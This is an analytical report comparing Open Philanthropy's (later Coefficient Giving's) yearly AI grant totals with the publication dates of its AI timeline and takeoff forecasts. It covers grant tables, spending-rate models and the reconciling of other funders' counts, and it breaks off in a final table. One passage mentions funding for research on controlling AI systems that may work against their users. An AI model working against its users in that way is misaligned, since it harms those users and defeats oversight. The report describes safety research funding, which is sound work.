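# Open Philanthropy's yearly AI grants compared with the dates of its AI forecast reports

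## Why compare AI grants with the dates of forecast reports?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff advise very wealthy donors on what to fund. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Since 2015 the organisation has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including technical safety research and AI policy. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff published several long reports that estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and how quickly AI might improve around that time.

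The forecasts may have influenced Open Philanthropy's AI grants, because a funder who comes to expect transformative AI in twenty years rather than eighty has a reason to spend sooner. The reports and grants are both dated, so readers can compare their timing. How to interpret the comparison depends on who decides the spending and how a forecast could affect that decision.

### The organisation and its main funder

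Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011, while setting up Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell to ask how to give well on a large scale. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces Open Philanthropy to that meeting, which led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project whose staff could look into any cause anywhere. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, left GiveWell in June 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019.

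Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that, after the 2017 separation, the new company would employ staff and recommend grants, while Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor gives to charities) would make them. A rise in AI grants therefore requires both staff who find something to recommend and a foundation willing to pay. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the staff as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of the organisation's history. Other donors joined later and supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by its chief executive, Berger (2025). The public grants database generally leaves their money out.

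Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A forecast can affect when they give the money and how much of it goes to AI rather than to malaria or farm animals, though they plan to give it away regardless. The staff choose causes by their importance, how little others spend on them, and how much a grant could achieve. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive early directly raises the importance of AI as a cause.

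The databases record commitments, not payments. A commitment is a decision to give a grantee a stated sum, which may be paid at once or over several years. Good Ventures lists an award date and an amount for each grant, but no payment dates. If a funder awards $3 million in December 2021 for three years of work, the database puts all of it in 2021, although the grantee will spend nearly all of it later. The award date is still more useful for a comparison with forecasts, because it is closer to the decision that a forecast could have influenced. Its drawback is that a year with many long grants looks like a sudden jump in activity.

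### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

"Transformative AI" is the organisation's own term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system or technology can meet in any of these ways:

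- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

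"Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. A system that far surpassed people in a few sciences but failed at ordinary work might still count as transformative. Because there are more ways to reach transformative AI than AGI, a forecaster could reasonably expect it sooner.

A timeline report estimates when transformative AI will arrive, usually as a probability by a certain year. In 2016, for instance, Karnofsky estimated a chance of at least 10% within twenty years. Forecasters also quote a median, the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%.

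A takeoff report estimates how quickly AI goes from being very useful to being far beyond human ability. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how fast capabilities might improve as AI approaches and passes human level. He estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Forecasters can agree on timelines but disagree about takeoff speed. For example, two forecasters might both expect AI to be able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2050, while one expects the rise from 20% to take a year and the other expects it to take fifteen.

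Named staff members wrote these reports. In a reading list from October 2024, Open Philanthropy staff wrote that the organisation had no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff and grantees often disagreed. A published forecast could therefore change a grant budget only if someone with authority over the grants believed it and acted on it.

### How a forecast could change a budget

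In 2016, Karnofsky was already justifying Open Philanthropy's AI spending partly by how soon transformative AI might arrive. He wrote that if he had not thought it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but the organisation would not have ranked it as highly as it planned to.

A funder can spend money on research now, or invest it so that it grows and can buy more research later. If AI arrives early, the later research may come too late to matter.

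Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out why early arrival might deserve more weight than its probability suggests. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Under that assumption an extra unit of work adds less the more work there is going to be. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, and each unit counts for more. The value of soon-work relative to later-work is then a product of three ratios:

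[p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected a handful of guesses from colleagues at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. Work aimed at early arrival was therefore estimated to be roughly three times as valuable, although the same people thought early arrival much less likely.

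A timeline report affects this formula mainly through p. If a report persuaded a reader to double the first ratio, from 0.22 to 0.44, the answer would double too. But the inputs are uncertain, and guesses for the first ratio alone ran from 0.17 to 1.7. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work in the future and both fields grow exponentially. That model reversed the result, making later work about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two.

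His models compare kinds of work but don't address how fast a funder should spend its capital. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and each year spends some and invests the rest. For a safety problem of medium difficulty, the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030 was about 30% of capital a year if the median AGI arrival date was 2030, about 12% if it was 2040, and 10% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the actual rate at the time was 3% or less.

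The model in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also gives higher spending rates for shorter timelines, but its rates are much lower than Cook and Corlouer's. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade. With a median around 2050, it peaked at 3%, and with a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for fifty years. Much of the gap probably arises because Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, whereas the funder in the essay also values money left over afterwards. In an earlier draft of the essay, which gave leftover money no value, the best rate was far higher.

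Both models rest on guessed inputs, and neither can be used to set a real foundation's spending. In both, an earlier date generally raises the best rate of spending. This makes the comparison of dates worth attempting, but it isn't enough to predict how large a response to expect.

The speed of takeoff determines how long a funder has to respond. If AI improves slowly past the point where it is plainly useful, a funder can hold money back, watch for clear signs of danger, and spend heavily once they appear. A takeoff of a few months rules this out, because researchers need years to train and laws take time to pass. This suggests that a forecast of fast takeoff should move spending earlier, though Cook and Corlouer's results make that conclusion less certain. They included an optional "fire alarm", a short period before AGI in which the funder knows it is coming and can spend on last-minute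 work. A six-month alarm improved the outcome by 36% and a one-year alarm by 56%. With their inputs, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which they had not expected. A forecast of slow takeoff, with plenty of warning, might therefore not be a reason to wait.

None of this helps if there is nothing good to fund. A reader who commented on the essay supposed that Open Philanthropy set its pace by whether it could find good projects, whatever its timelines. The essay's author conceded that the ideal spending rate could be irrelevant if there were too few projects to absorb the money, but thought it would matter again as the field grew. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that timelines had apparently shortened, and that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" was a central and open question. He said the answer depended in large part on the supply of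 cost-effective opportunities.

### What the order of dates could show

If grants rose before the reports came out, publication cannot have caused that first rise. The beliefs behind the reports still could have, since people often hold a view for years before writing it up, as Karnofsky's 2016 estimate illustrates. In that case, the reports look more like an examination of an earlier decision than its cause, though they may have helped sustain the spending afterwards.

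If the reports came first and grants rose over the next year or two, the dates would fit the idea that the forecasts led to the increase. Some delay would be expected, because staff have to find and vet grantees and a small field takes time to grow. But nobody knows how long a delay to allow, and if the allowance is long enough, almost any later rise would fit.

Increases in reports and grants would be hardest to interpret if they happened together. Rapid progress in AI could have prompted staff to write and the funder to spend, with neither affecting the other. Or the forecasts could have reached the people who decide on grants before publication. In *AMA*, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the timeline reports, described her job in early 2021 as "cause prioritization and AI". She also wrote that she was trying to work out how much risk the last dollar spent on the long-term future might remove.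 Colleagues who discussed this question with her would not have needed to wait for the final report.

The totals might also change with no visible relation to the reports. That would point to other influences, such as the supply of good applicants, the number of staff, the size of Moskovitz's fortune or a few very large grants, but it would not show that the forecasts had no effect. A report that confirmed what the funder already assumed would not change the budget. An earlier expected date could also move money from training future researchers to research that is useful now, as Cotton-Barratt's analysis implies, without changing the yearly total.

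The order of events alone cannot show whether a forecast report influenced AI grants. Grants that rose after a report might have risen anyway, and grants that rose before it might still reflect its findings if the funder learned of them before publication. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in 2022, in the middle of the years in which the reports appeared, and a funder could have responded to that without reading any of them.

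## How much did Open Philanthropy grant for AI each year?

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $72 million of AI grants for 2022, and the confirmed entries for 2021 add up to almost exactly the same amount. In earlier years a single grant often made up most of the total, such as $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 or $55 million for a new think tank at Georgetown University in 2019. The yearly totals are sums of individual entries, and the 2022 list looks nearly complete. The 2021 list has several very large grants and some small ones, and other years have only a few confirmed amounts or none.

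By the end of November 2022, Open Philanthropy had awarded $70.9 million of the $72.3 million it granted for AI that year. It awarded another $1.3 million in December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the release can't explain the 2022 total, though it may have affected later years.

### What an entry contains

DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a public copy of the downloadable file, has columns for each grant's title, the organisation's name, the focus area, the amount and the date. The focus area is the programme to which Open Philanthropy assigned the grant, and the date is the month of the award.

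The grants data has no field for a grant's length. Open Philanthropy gave the length of some grants on their individual pages, in phrases such as "over five years", but many pages don't mention one. Dividing grant amounts across the years they cover therefore requires checking each grant's page.

An entry can also cover several grants. Open Philanthropy recorded four separate grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, as a single entry for 2021. A $14.5 million entry from April 2022, "Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems", paid for several projects, and an entry of $113,372 combined support for a number of individuals. A count of grants is therefore a count of entries, and it understates how many people and groups received money.

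Good Ventures keeps a parallel list, the *Grants Database*, which had 2,289 grants across all causes in mid-2025. Its fields are nearly the same as those in Open Philanthropy's list. The main difference is that Good Ventures can attach several topics to one grant. For instance, it filed the 2021 class of Open Philanthropy's fellowship for AI researchers under both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so adding the totals for those two topics would count the fellowship twice.

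### Selecting the AI grants

The narrow count includes every grant with the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Users could filter for these grants on the website, but the downloadable file was much less reliable. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found 107 AI grants on the website and only three with that label in the file. Its author treated the website as correct.

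The website had smaller faults. One version of the filtered list gave no amount for a grant to the University of Texas at Austin, which a spreadsheet would count as zero. Another grant to the university, $885,000 for AI safety research, had the label "Global Catastrophic Risks" in the filtered list.

Copies of the grant records add errors of their own, and in the cases that can be checked, they match the grant pages more often on amounts than on labels. For example, Longterm Wiki, a website that republishes the records, gives the right amount for a $2,995,207 grant to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. But its entry, *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, files the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", even though its text places the grant in the AI focus area.

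Grants labelled as AI in 2022 included funding for technical research, policy think tanks, training programmes for new researchers, and $110,000 for an independent journalist. They also included research on where AI is heading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $13.3 million to study AI trends and their effects, and the forecasting group Epoch received $2.0 million. Together with two smaller grants, this kind of research received $15.6 million, about a fifth of the year's total. The yearly totals therefore include some money for forecasting by outsiders. Such grants could rise because Open Philanthropy had become more interested in timelines, even if no forecast had yet changed its views.

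### Amounts that change after the award

Open Philanthropy sometimes changed the amount of a grant long after awarding it, replacing the old figure and usually adding a short note with the month of the change. In January 2021, for example, it awarded a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246, with a note that it changed in April 2024.

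Older listings show that some recorded grants have changed. Good Ventures once listed the 2021 support for Redwood Research as two grants totaling $8,790,000, while Open Philanthropy's page lists four grants totaling $9,420,000. An early listing of a grant for interns at CHAI, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave the amount as $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists what appears to be the same grant at $1,050,000 over two years, after a change in May 2025.

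The totals below count each grant's latest amount in the year of the original award. This is simple, but it makes some spending look earlier than it was when compared with the dates of the forecasts. For example, if staff added money to the internship grant in 2025, the addition still counts towards the year they first awarded it.

The two databases sometimes disagree without explanation. For the 2021 fellowship class, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,300,000 and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1,000,000. The totals below use Open Philanthropy's own page in such cases. These differences have little effect on the yearly totals. The fellowship discrepancy and the increase for Redwood together come to $930,000, a little over 1% of the 2021 total.

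### One grant counted in two ways

The largest AI grant of these years went to Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises American policymakers on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant as $55,000,000 over five years, awarded in January 2019.

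In the award-year series, all $55 million falls in 2019. In the spread series, $11 million falls in each year from 2019 to 2023. The grant's five years match calendar years because it is dated January.

CSET then received two more grants. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $8,000,000 to "augment" the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. It gave no term for this grant, so the whole sum counts toward 2021 in both series. In August 2021 it awarded another $38,920,000 over three years, or about $13.0 million a year.

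| CSET grants, $ million | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year series | 55.0 | 0 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 101.9 |
| Spread series | 11.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 101.9 |

The yearly figures in the second row add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.

In the award-year row, support for CSET appears to stop twice, although the centre had money throughout. In the spread row, support nearly triples in 2021 and then falls by a quarter, which is closer to what CSET had available to spend.

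The spread series only approximates when the money was paid. It gives the award year a full year's share, even when the award came late in the year. Spreading the August 2021 grant month by month would put only $5.4 million of it in 2021 and about $7.6 million in 2024. A new centre also needs time to hire, so it probably spends less than an equal share in its first year. The money for the later years wasn't completely settled in 2019 either. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left. It also explained that the 2019 grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started, a reason for the high 2019 total that is unrelated to AI timelines.

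### The yearly totals

The table covers every AI-labelled grant with a confirmed amount and year, counted by the same two methods. Grants without a stated term are counted in their award year. Two-thirds of the 18-month grant to Redwood Research in 2022 is counted in 2022 and one-third in 2023. A dash marks a year in which Open Philanthropy made AI grants but no amounts are confirmed.

| Year | Award-year total, $ million | Spread total, $ million | Grants counted | Largest grant counted |
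|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | — | — | — | — |
| 2016 | — | — | — | — |
| 2017 | at least 30.0 | at least 10.0 | 1 | OpenAI, 30.0 |
| 2018 | — | at least 10.0 | — | — |
| 2019 | at least 56.8 | at least 21.7 | 3 | CSET, 55.0 |
| 2020 | — | at least 11.7 | — | — |
| 2021 | at least 72.3 | about 48 | 15 | CSET, 38.9 |
| 2022 | about 72.3 | about 95 | 47 | Alignment projects, 14.5 |
| 2023 | — | at least 29.9 | — | — |
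| 2024 | 11.1 (July to October only) | at least 13.5 | 10 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 5.1 |

The figures for two of the three 2019 grants come from copies on Longterm Wiki. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists a grant of $1,111,000 over three years for a group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists a grant of $705,000. The table divides this grant equally over two years, which is a rough estimate because the grant paid for two years of support for CHAI but only one year of support for machine learning researchers.

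Other evidence limits how much the missing grants could add. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported in March 2019 that Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million for AI so far, including $55 million for CSET. Subtracting the CSET and OpenAI grants leaves about $25 million for all other AI grants up to that date, including CHAI's first grant from August 2016.

The Effective Altruism Forum analysis gives a second limit. It fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021, and such a line always passes through the average of its points. Its slope and its projection for 2025 therefore imply an average of about $31 million a year, or about $216 million over the seven years in 2020 dollars. That is about $57 million more than the table's $159 million for the same years. If roughly $25 million of the difference belongs to the period before March 2019, about $32 million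 is left for the rest of 2019, all of 2020 and the small grants of 2021. The inflation adjustment makes this figure rough, but even if all $32 million went out in 2020, that year's total would have been less than half of the total for 2021 or 2022.

The ten grants for 2024 come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. They range from $30,000 for a university research group to $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and are a small part of the year's AI grants. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do, but the four grants for such tests among the ten total $3.8 million. He put the year's commitments to technical AI safety at roughly $50 million. Adding the think tank's grant would bring the AI total for 2024 to at least $55 million.

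In the award-year series, the 2021 and 2022 totals are level. In the spread series, the 2022 total is about twice the 2021 total. The main reason is that $26 million from the 2019 and 2021 grants to CSET and the 2021 grant to CHAI carries over into 2022, while only $3.6 million of 2022 awards carries over into 2023.

Part of that gap comes from grants with no stated length. If the two largest grants of 2022, for alignment projects and for MIT, each ran for three years, the spread total for 2022 would fall from $95 million to about $77 million, still well above the total for 2021. On either figure, Open Philanthropy's grantees probably had more of its AI money to spend in 2022 than in 2021, even though it committed about the same amount in both years.

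### How few grants make the peaks

Eleven entries of $5 million or more account for $202 million. Several of them went to the same organisations.

| Award date | Grantee or purpose | Amount, $ million | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | 30.0 | 3 years |
| January 2019 | CSET | 55.0 | 5 years |
| January 2021 | CHAI | 12.0 | 5 years |
| January 2021 | CSET | 8.0 | none given |
| August 2021 | CSET | 38.9 | 3 years |
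| Late 2021 | Redwood Research | 9.4 | none given |
| March 2022 | MIT, AI trends and impacts | 13.3 | not confirmed |
| April 2022 | Alignment projects on deep learning | 14.5 | not confirmed |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | 10.7 | 18 months |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | 5.2 | not confirmed |
| August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 5.1 | not confirmed |

Open Philanthropy stated in 2025 that it had made more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million, so the eleven entries are about 3% of the grants and about 45% of the money. The list leaves out CHAI's 2016 grant because its amount is unconfirmed, and it may be missing other large grants from the years with dashes.

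The 2017 peak reflects one decision, a commitment of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a small laboratory. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the partnership. The 2019 peak also reflects one decision, to fund CSET, which received all but $1.8 million of the confirmed total. In 2021, the two CSET grants, the CHAI grant and the Redwood grant made up 94% of the confirmed total. The remaining eleven grants totaled $4.0 million, and the smallest was $3,000 for a conference workshop.

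The award-year totals for 2021 and 2022 were about level, but the 2022 money was spread more widely. The three largest grants in 2022 made up 53% of the total, and 15 grants were worth $1 million or more. Half of the 47 grants were for about $309,000 or less. Without CSET, the confirmed total for 2021 would have been $25.4 million, compared with $72.3 million in 2022, when CSET received nothing under the AI label. Small grants missing from the 2021 list would narrow that difference, but it is large enough to suggest that the programme supported many more organisations in 2022.

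Large swings from year to year are common when grant sizes are so uneven. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* tested the sizes of its 107 grants against a normal distribution, in which most values lie near the average, and decisively rejected it, but the logarithms of the sizes did fit one. With sizes distributed this way, most grants are small, a few are enormous, and each year's total depends heavily on whether it includes any of those few.

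Small differences in timing can therefore change the apparent trend. If Open Philanthropy had awarded the $38.9 million for CSET in January 2022 instead of August 2021, the totals would have been $33 million for 2021 and $111 million for 2022. Funding would appear to rise steeply in 2022 instead of staying flat, only because the same grant was made five months later. A comparison between yearly totals and a report's publication date is weak evidence if the timing of one grant could reverse it.

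### What the database leaves out

The biggest gap in the narrow count is AI work under other labels. Open Philanthropy had a separate programme called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", later renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which aims to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. For 2022, the database lists 44 grants under that label totalling $72.5 million, almost the same as the AI total.

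Only part of that money belongs in a broad count of AI spending. The programme gave $2.0 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on the effects of advanced AI. It also gave $8.9 million for a shared office at Harvard Square and $730,000 for a magazine, but it is much less clear how much of those sums concerned AI. The 2022 total is $74 million with only BlueDot added and $145 million with the whole programme added. The choice of which grants to count therefore affects the total far more than any of the later changes to amounts.

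Open Philanthropy's AI label doesn't closely follow the subject of the work. In 2021 and 2022 Open Philanthropy filed its grants for MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, under the AI label. It filed grants for ARENA, which teaches engineers the skills for similar jobs, under capacity building. Open Philanthropy described ARENA's purpose as contributing directly to AI alignment, so a reader searching for AI grants by topic would expect to find ARENA's grants.

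The same question arises with other labels. In September 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $8.0 million to an intelligence and security research laboratory for forecasting platforms. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists that grant under "Forecasting" but lists a smaller grant to the company Hypermind for AI forecasting under the AI label. The problem had grown by June 2025, when a single $25.6 million grant to BlueDot was listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

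Berger said the database omits most money from other donors because Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for their work or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff advised dozens of other donors on grants worth tens of millions of dollars across nearly all its causes. The amount that went to AI isn't public. The organisation's first pooled fund, which raised $104 million, was for reducing lead poisoning, not AI.

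Open Philanthropy's public database may have left out some grants. Its page linked to a set of principles for deciding which grants to include, so the list was a selection, and the share it covered is unknown. The database included grants, contracts and investments that staff recommended to funders, but not the cost of the staff's own research. The yearly totals therefore leave out most of the AI spending that went into the forecast reports.

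Berger warned in March 2025 that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work" because giving by other donors had grown. He added that it was almost entirely redundant with Good Ventures' list and that the organisation might retire it. The warning applies mainly to 2024 and later, because Open Philanthropy only began working with other donors in earnest in 2024. For the earlier peaks, the labels and missing terms are more serious problems.

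Since its change of name, Coefficient Giving has organised its public pages around funds. In March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, the old address of the grants database led to a general page about those funds. The address of at least one old AI grant led to the page of the Navigating Transformative AI fund, where Longterm Wiki recorded a running count of more than 480 grants, with no yearly totals. In 2025 Good Ventures still offered its whole list of grants as one downloadable file. That file is the best starting point for filling in the years marked with dashes, though the terms of each grant would still have to be found on its own page.

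## Do other counts of the spending agree?

Several people have added up Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and their totals for the years up to 2023 agree to within a few million dollars. The published figures for later years differ much more, ranging from $46 million to $168 million for 2024 and from $157 million to about $400 million for 2025. Most of the difference is because the figures cover different kinds of work.

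### Totals up to 2023

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025) is the most complete of these counts. McAleese analysed the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders, and found that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. The median grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants.

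He doesn't give an end date for the $336 million, but it probably covers grants up to the end of 2023. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis by Vasco Grilo, implies about $216 million for 2015 to 2021. Adding the database's $72 million for 2022 and McAleese's $46 million for 2023 gives $334 million.

The two counts are this close partly by luck. Grilo's amounts are in 2020 dollars, while McAleese's appear to be in each year's dollars. McAleese also left out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, because he counted that fund's own spending separately. Both men worked from the same database, so their agreement is good evidence that the sums are right, but both would have missed any grant that Open Philanthropy never published.

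The $46 million figure for 2023 fills a gap in the database entries confirmed so far and is 36% below the totals for 2021 and 2022. The fall is smaller if each multi-year grant is spread evenly over its term. About $30 million of earlier awards carried over into 2023, so grantees had at most about $76 million that year, compared with about $95 million in 2022. McAleese attributed most of the variation between years to long grants, citing the five-year grant to CHAI as an example.

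80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that all donors in effective altruism together spent $40 million on AI risk in 2019. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The estimate, made in early 2020, uses the average of Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019, because the grants were "lumpy" and often ran for three years or more. It also includes a share of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors to AI, biosecurity and similar causes, divided among those causes by impression.

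If about a third of that $30 million from other donors went to AI, matching AI's share of all spending on those causes, then other donors gave AI $10 million a year and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, or $90 million over three years. The confirmed grants for 2017 and 2019 total $86.8 million, with nothing counted for 2018, so the estimate is about right or slightly low. The yearly estimate is well below the $56.8 million confirmed for 2019 only because it spreads the $55 million for CSET over three years.

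Other early estimates depend heavily on what they include. McAleese cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that all funders together spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. One year's share of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was larger than that, so the estimate must have left out most or all of the grant.

### A forecast made in 2022

In July 2022, Grilo used the grants to predict future spending. He did the work as a paid trial for a job at Epoch, the forecasting group. He converted the amounts of 107 grants to 2020 dollars and fitted two straight lines, one to the size of each grant by date and one to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021.

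| | Yearly total | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, $ million a year | 9.34 | −0.257 |
| Standard error of the slope | 4.88 | 0.417 |
| Intercept, $ million | −18,800 | 522 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.650 | −0.060 |
| R² | 0.423 | 0.0036 |
| p-value | 0.114 | 0.539 |

The intercept is the line's value in the year 0, so it has no practical meaning. Written around the middle year, the line for yearly totals is:

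total = 31 + 9.34 × (year − 2018), in millions of 2020 dollars

Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose by about $9 million a year on average. A line fitted to the yearly totals accounts for 42% of their variation (R² = 0.42). If spending had no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, upward or downward, about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11). Grilo reported this as roughly 90% confidence that spending had grown, but a p-value doesn't give the probability that a trend is real. The sizes of individual grants had no detectable trend.

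The line gives $96 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. Grilo added inflation of 1.75% a year, the average for 2010 to 2020, and arrived at $105 million. For 2030 he predicted $170 million. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expected less at the time, with $70.4 million for 2025 and $125 million for 2030.

Seven yearly totals are too few for a precise forecast. The standard formula, applied to the errors in the table, gives a 90% range for 2025 of about $8 million to $185 million in 2020 dollars. The forecast also depends heavily on when the largest grants were made. If CSET's $38.9 million grant had come in 2022 instead of 2021, the slope would fall to about $5 million a year and the 2025 forecast to just under $70 million, almost the same as the Metaculus figure.

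The next table compares the line, with Grilo's inflation rate, to the closest available count for each later year.

| Year | Forecast line, $ million | Actual, $ million | What the actual figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 72 | All grants with the AI label |
| 2023 | 82 | 46 | AI safety grants in McAleese's count |
| 2024 | 93 | at least 51 | Technical AI safety and one policy grant |
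| 2025 | 105 | at least 157 | Technical AI safety only |

The line was almost exactly right for 2022, far too high for 2023, and too low for 2025. Inflation explains part of the 2025 error. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, much faster than Grilo assumed, and adjusting for that rise turns his $96 million into about $120 million. The $157 million that the organisation committed to technical AI safety in 2025 is still about 30% higher.

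Grilo counted everything under the AI label, including think tanks and policy work, so a comparable total for 2025 would be more than $157 million and the forecast would be further off. The wider figure of $351 million, which includes technical safety, security and the training of new people, is nearly three times the inflation-adjusted forecast. That figure is too broad, however, because Open Philanthropy filed much of its spending on training under labels that Grilo didn't count. On either figure, spending grew faster than the 2015 to 2021 trend, but only the $351 million figure is outside the wide 90% range, and it is well outside.

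### The organisation's own totals

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. A year earlier, Berger gave the 2024 amount as roughly $50 million, probably the same sum rounded.

One grant made up nearly a quarter of the 2025 total for technical AI safety. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million, mainly to study how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Without that grant, technical AI safety would have received about $120 million, still more than two and a half times the 2024 amount. Unlike the 2019 peak, the rise therefore doesn't depend on one large award.

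Coefficient Giving reports wider totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an early September post by the head of its work on both subjects. Its spending on "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people to work on the problem) was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The post counts biosecurity separately, at $30 million for 2024, $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for the first eight months of 2026.

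Subtracting technical AI safety from the wider totals leaves $122 million for 2024 and $194 million for 2025. That remainder grew by 59%, while technical AI safety grew by 240%. If both sets of totals define technical research the same way, the organisation committed more than twice as much to security and fieldbuilding as to technical research in 2024.

By the wider totals, spending rose by 16%, from $145 million in 2022 to $168 million in 2024, about twice as fast as American consumer prices. The 2022 total combines the $72 million in the database with spending by the separate capacity-building programme. Comparing the 2024 total with the $72 million alone would leave out that programme and make spending appear to have more than doubled. The two wider totals still differ somewhat in scope, because the capacity-building programme also paid for work unrelated to AI in 2022 and the 2024 total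 may include programmes that didn't exist in 2022.

The organisation's wider totals may also include money from donors other than Good Ventures, which could account for part of any difference between those totals and a count of the public database. These donors gave more than $200 million through the organisation in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount, according to Coefficient Giving's letter. The letter doesn't divide this money by cause, so the amount that went to AI is unknown.

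### Reconciling 2024 and 2025

Coefficient Giving also lists grants on its funds' pages. By the summer of 2026, the pages for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund together listed 226 grants for 2025, totaling about $400 million. The table compares this total with the others, starting with technical AI safety for each year.

| Year | $ million | What it covers | Source | Reason for the difference |
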